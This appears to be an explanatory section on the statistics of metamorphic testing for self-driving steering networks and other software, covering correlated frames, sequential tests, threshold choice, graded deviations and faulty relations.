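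Real errors may include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. In DeepRoad's rain test, Chauffeur had 71 deviations above 40°, although most of its violations were between 10° and 20°. The tester should therefore count the large deviations instead of estimating their number from the standard deviation.

Showing that large shifts are rare takes a lot of data. If none of 1,000 independent frames shifts by more than 5°, the true share of such frames could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). To show that the share is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 independent frames without a shift that large.

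### Neighbouring frames repeat each other

All these calculations assume independent frames, but at 20 images a second, neighbouring frames show almost the same road.

Let r be the correlation between the shift on one frame and the shift on the next, and suppose the correlation fades steadily over later frames. Then n frames are worth about

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. For the 1,000 frames in the example:

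| Correlation r | Worth how many independent frames | Standard error | 90% interval for the mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.047° | 0.12° to 0.28° |
| 0.5 | 333 | 0.082° | 0.06° to 0.34° |
| 0.9 | 53 | 0.207° | −0.14° to 0.54° |

At a correlation of 0.9, the data no longer support either conclusion from the example. The 0.2° shift is only about one standard error, so the tester can't say that fog changes the steering. The interval also extends beyond 0.5°, so the tester can't say that the shift is within the margin. Restoring the original precision would take 19,000 frames, or about 16 minutes of driving instead of 50 seconds.

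Guderlei and colleagues explicitly assume that the outputs are independent and that the software keeps no memory between runs. Chauffeur breaks the second condition by design, because two consecutive outputs share nearly all of their 100 input images.

A simple remedy is to cut the recording into stretches of about ten seconds, average the shift over each, and treat each average as one observation. The 50-second recording then provides five observations, which better reflects how much driving it contains. Large deviations should likewise be counted by event, so twenty bad frames caused by one puddle count once. If every stretch comes from the same road on the same afternoon, even the averages are too strongly correlated, so a few minutes from each of many roads are more informative than an hour from one.

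### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

In a sequential test, the tester checks the evidence after every case and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. The calculation of the false-alarm rate has to account for this stopping rule, because a tester who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

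*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari et al., 2022) tests an American tax program with metamorphic relations. In one relation, claiming a certain tax credit should not change the result for married couples who earn too much to qualify for it. The tool generates a taxpayer and random follow-up versions, then counts a failure if the results deviate from the relation by more than 1.0, in a program that calculates in dollars.

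Their question is whether at least a share θ of the follow-ups to one source case would pass. If none fails, the number of passes they require is

K ≥ log B / −log θ

where B is the strength of evidence they want. With B = 100 and θ = 95%, K is 90. A program that passed exactly 95% of the time would manage 90 passes in a row only about once in 100 attempts.

This carries over well to a single road scene. The tester can keep one photograph and randomly choose the fog's thickness, the droplets' positions and the brightness for each follow-up image. Unlike neighbouring frames, these choices are independent of one another. But the result applies only to that scene and that mixture of weather.

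The 95% doesn't carry over. At 20 images a second, a 5% failure rate is one failure every second. Stricter shares need many more cases:

| Share that must pass | Passes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 90 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 46,050 |

A rule that allows no failures can also reject a good network. A network that passes 99.9% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing all 4,603 cases. To have an even chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 6,600 cases.

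The sequential probability ratio test, which Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues mention as an alternative, can tolerate a few failures. Suppose a pass rate of 99.9% is good enough and 99% is unacceptable, and the tester wants to be wrong about 1% of the time in either case. Each pass raises a running score slightly, and each failure lowers it much more. A network with no failures is accepted after 508 cases, and each failure adds about 254 to the number of passes it needs. A network that fails the first two cases is rejected immediately.

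### Setting a threshold from known faults

The pass share depends on a threshold for each image pair, and a tester can choose that threshold by trying several on cases with known verdicts. Suppose people have reviewed 1,000 image pairs and judged the steering acceptable in 900 and faulty in 100. These invented counts show what different thresholds would do:

| Report a violation above | False alarms (of 900) | Missed faults (of 100) |
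|---|---|---|
| 2° | 162 | 4 |
| 4° | 27 | 12 |
| 6° | 5 | 31 |
| 8° | 1 | 55 |

Lowering the threshold from 4° to 2° finds eight more faults but raises 135 more false alarms, or about 17 for each additional fault. A developer who has to review every alarm might keep the threshold at 4°. If a missed fault could cause a crash, 17 unnecessary reviews are a small burden. The table gives the ratio, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional fault found.

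The share of alarms that are false also depends on how many pairs are faulty. At 4°, 27 of the 115 alarms are false. If only 10 pairs in 1,000 were faulty instead of 100, and the error rates stayed the same, about 30 of 39 alarms would be false.

Labelled faults are scarce, so researchers often plant them. Yoo made 96 altered versions of a program that chooses features for a software release. Ten behaved exactly like the original, so no test could have caught them, and another 22 ran forever, so a timer caught them without any metamorphic relation. Using all 96 to set a threshold would include these impossible and trivial cases along with the useful ones. With steering networks, the tester should first check that a copy with a planted fault drives worse than the original. The tester should also try the final threshold on cases that weren't used to set it.

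### Grades instead of a single cut-off

A test can grade each deviation by size. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, published in May 2026, does this for a robot that looks for screws in laptops. One of its measures is the overlap between the predicted box and the real screw, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in overlap of up to 0.01 is minor, up to 0.05 small, up to 0.10 moderate, and anything more is large.

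These are the shares for three versions of the detector, leaving out the altered images on which it failed outright:

| Training images | Minor | Small | Moderate | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 29.6% | 59.9% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Screws and other objects | 25.0% | 57.4% | 14.9% | 2.6% |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 77.2% | 22.8% | 0.02% | 0% |

The study counts both moderate and large changes as violations, which gives the second version 1.7 times as many violations as the first. But it leaves the cut-offs to domain experts, and an expert who counted only large changes would find 27 times as many in the second version as in the first. The third version is the most stable under either rule, so an expert choosing among the three wouldn't need to decide on a cut-off.

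The first row describes 97,520 altered images made from only 331 photographs, so the percentages are less precise than they look. A search program also chose the alterations to cause as much error as possible, so the percentages don't predict how often the robot will make mistakes in normal use.

Measuring overlap can miss a change in the box's position. If the box is slightly too far left before the alteration and too far right by the same amount afterwards, its overlap with the screw is the same, and the study records no change. DeepTest's comparison with the human driver can likewise miss a change from steering too far to one side to steering too far to the other.

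### Is the program wrong, or the relation?

Even a large, well-measured deviation may occur because the requirement itself is false. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) look for the cause by recording which inputs break a relation. They tested a small calculator with 100 random pairs of digits. One relation was that multiplying both numbers by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. It failed in 1% of cases for addition, only when both digits were zero, and in 11% for multiplication, whenever at least one digit was zero.

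The relation failed more often for subtraction, so rule mining, which searches a log for conditions that occur together, was used to find out when. The relation holds when the first number is larger and fails when it is smaller. The published rules list equal numbers under both outcomes, but the relation fails for them because the difference is zero before and after. The tester can therefore add the precondition that the first number is larger, instead of reporting a bug.

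The calculator had no bugs, though, so every violation came from the relation. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the method recognises a faulty program. Duque-Torres and colleagues leave that for later work.

One risky rule of thumb is to assume that a relation doesn't apply to a program if it fails every time and the tester sees no obvious fault. The 2020 version of one tax program failed every test of a relation about couples who earn too much for a tax credit. The relation was correct, but the program never checked the couples' income.

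Driving tests could keep a similar log of fog thickness, bend radius, speed and traffic for every pair. The log could reveal missing preconditions, such as the one for the 50 km/h sign. If steering changes in fog only on left-hand bends, the network is more likely to be at fault, because the effect of fog shouldn't depend on the direction of the bend. Violations that occur only in thick fog are ambiguous, because either the network perceives the road poorly or no driver could have seen it. The log narrows down which images to look at, but somebody still has to work out the correct behaviour for a few of them. In the tax study, the correct answers to such questions came from the law.

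### The margin has to come from elsewhere

The 0.5° margin in the equivalence test has to come from a judgement about what is safe, which statistics can't provide. With 1,000 independent pairs, the network would pass at any margin wider than 0.28°. If neighbouring frames had a correlation of 0.9, the margin would have to be wider than 0.54°. A tester who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore always pass the network.

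The acceptable margin depends on how far the error moves the car at its speed, or on how much competent drivers vary. More data can't settle it, because a million images would measure the average shift almost exactly without showing whether that shift is acceptable. The tester should set separate margins for the average shift and for rare large ones, write them down before running the test, and publish the confidence interval with the verdict so that readers can apply a stricter margin.
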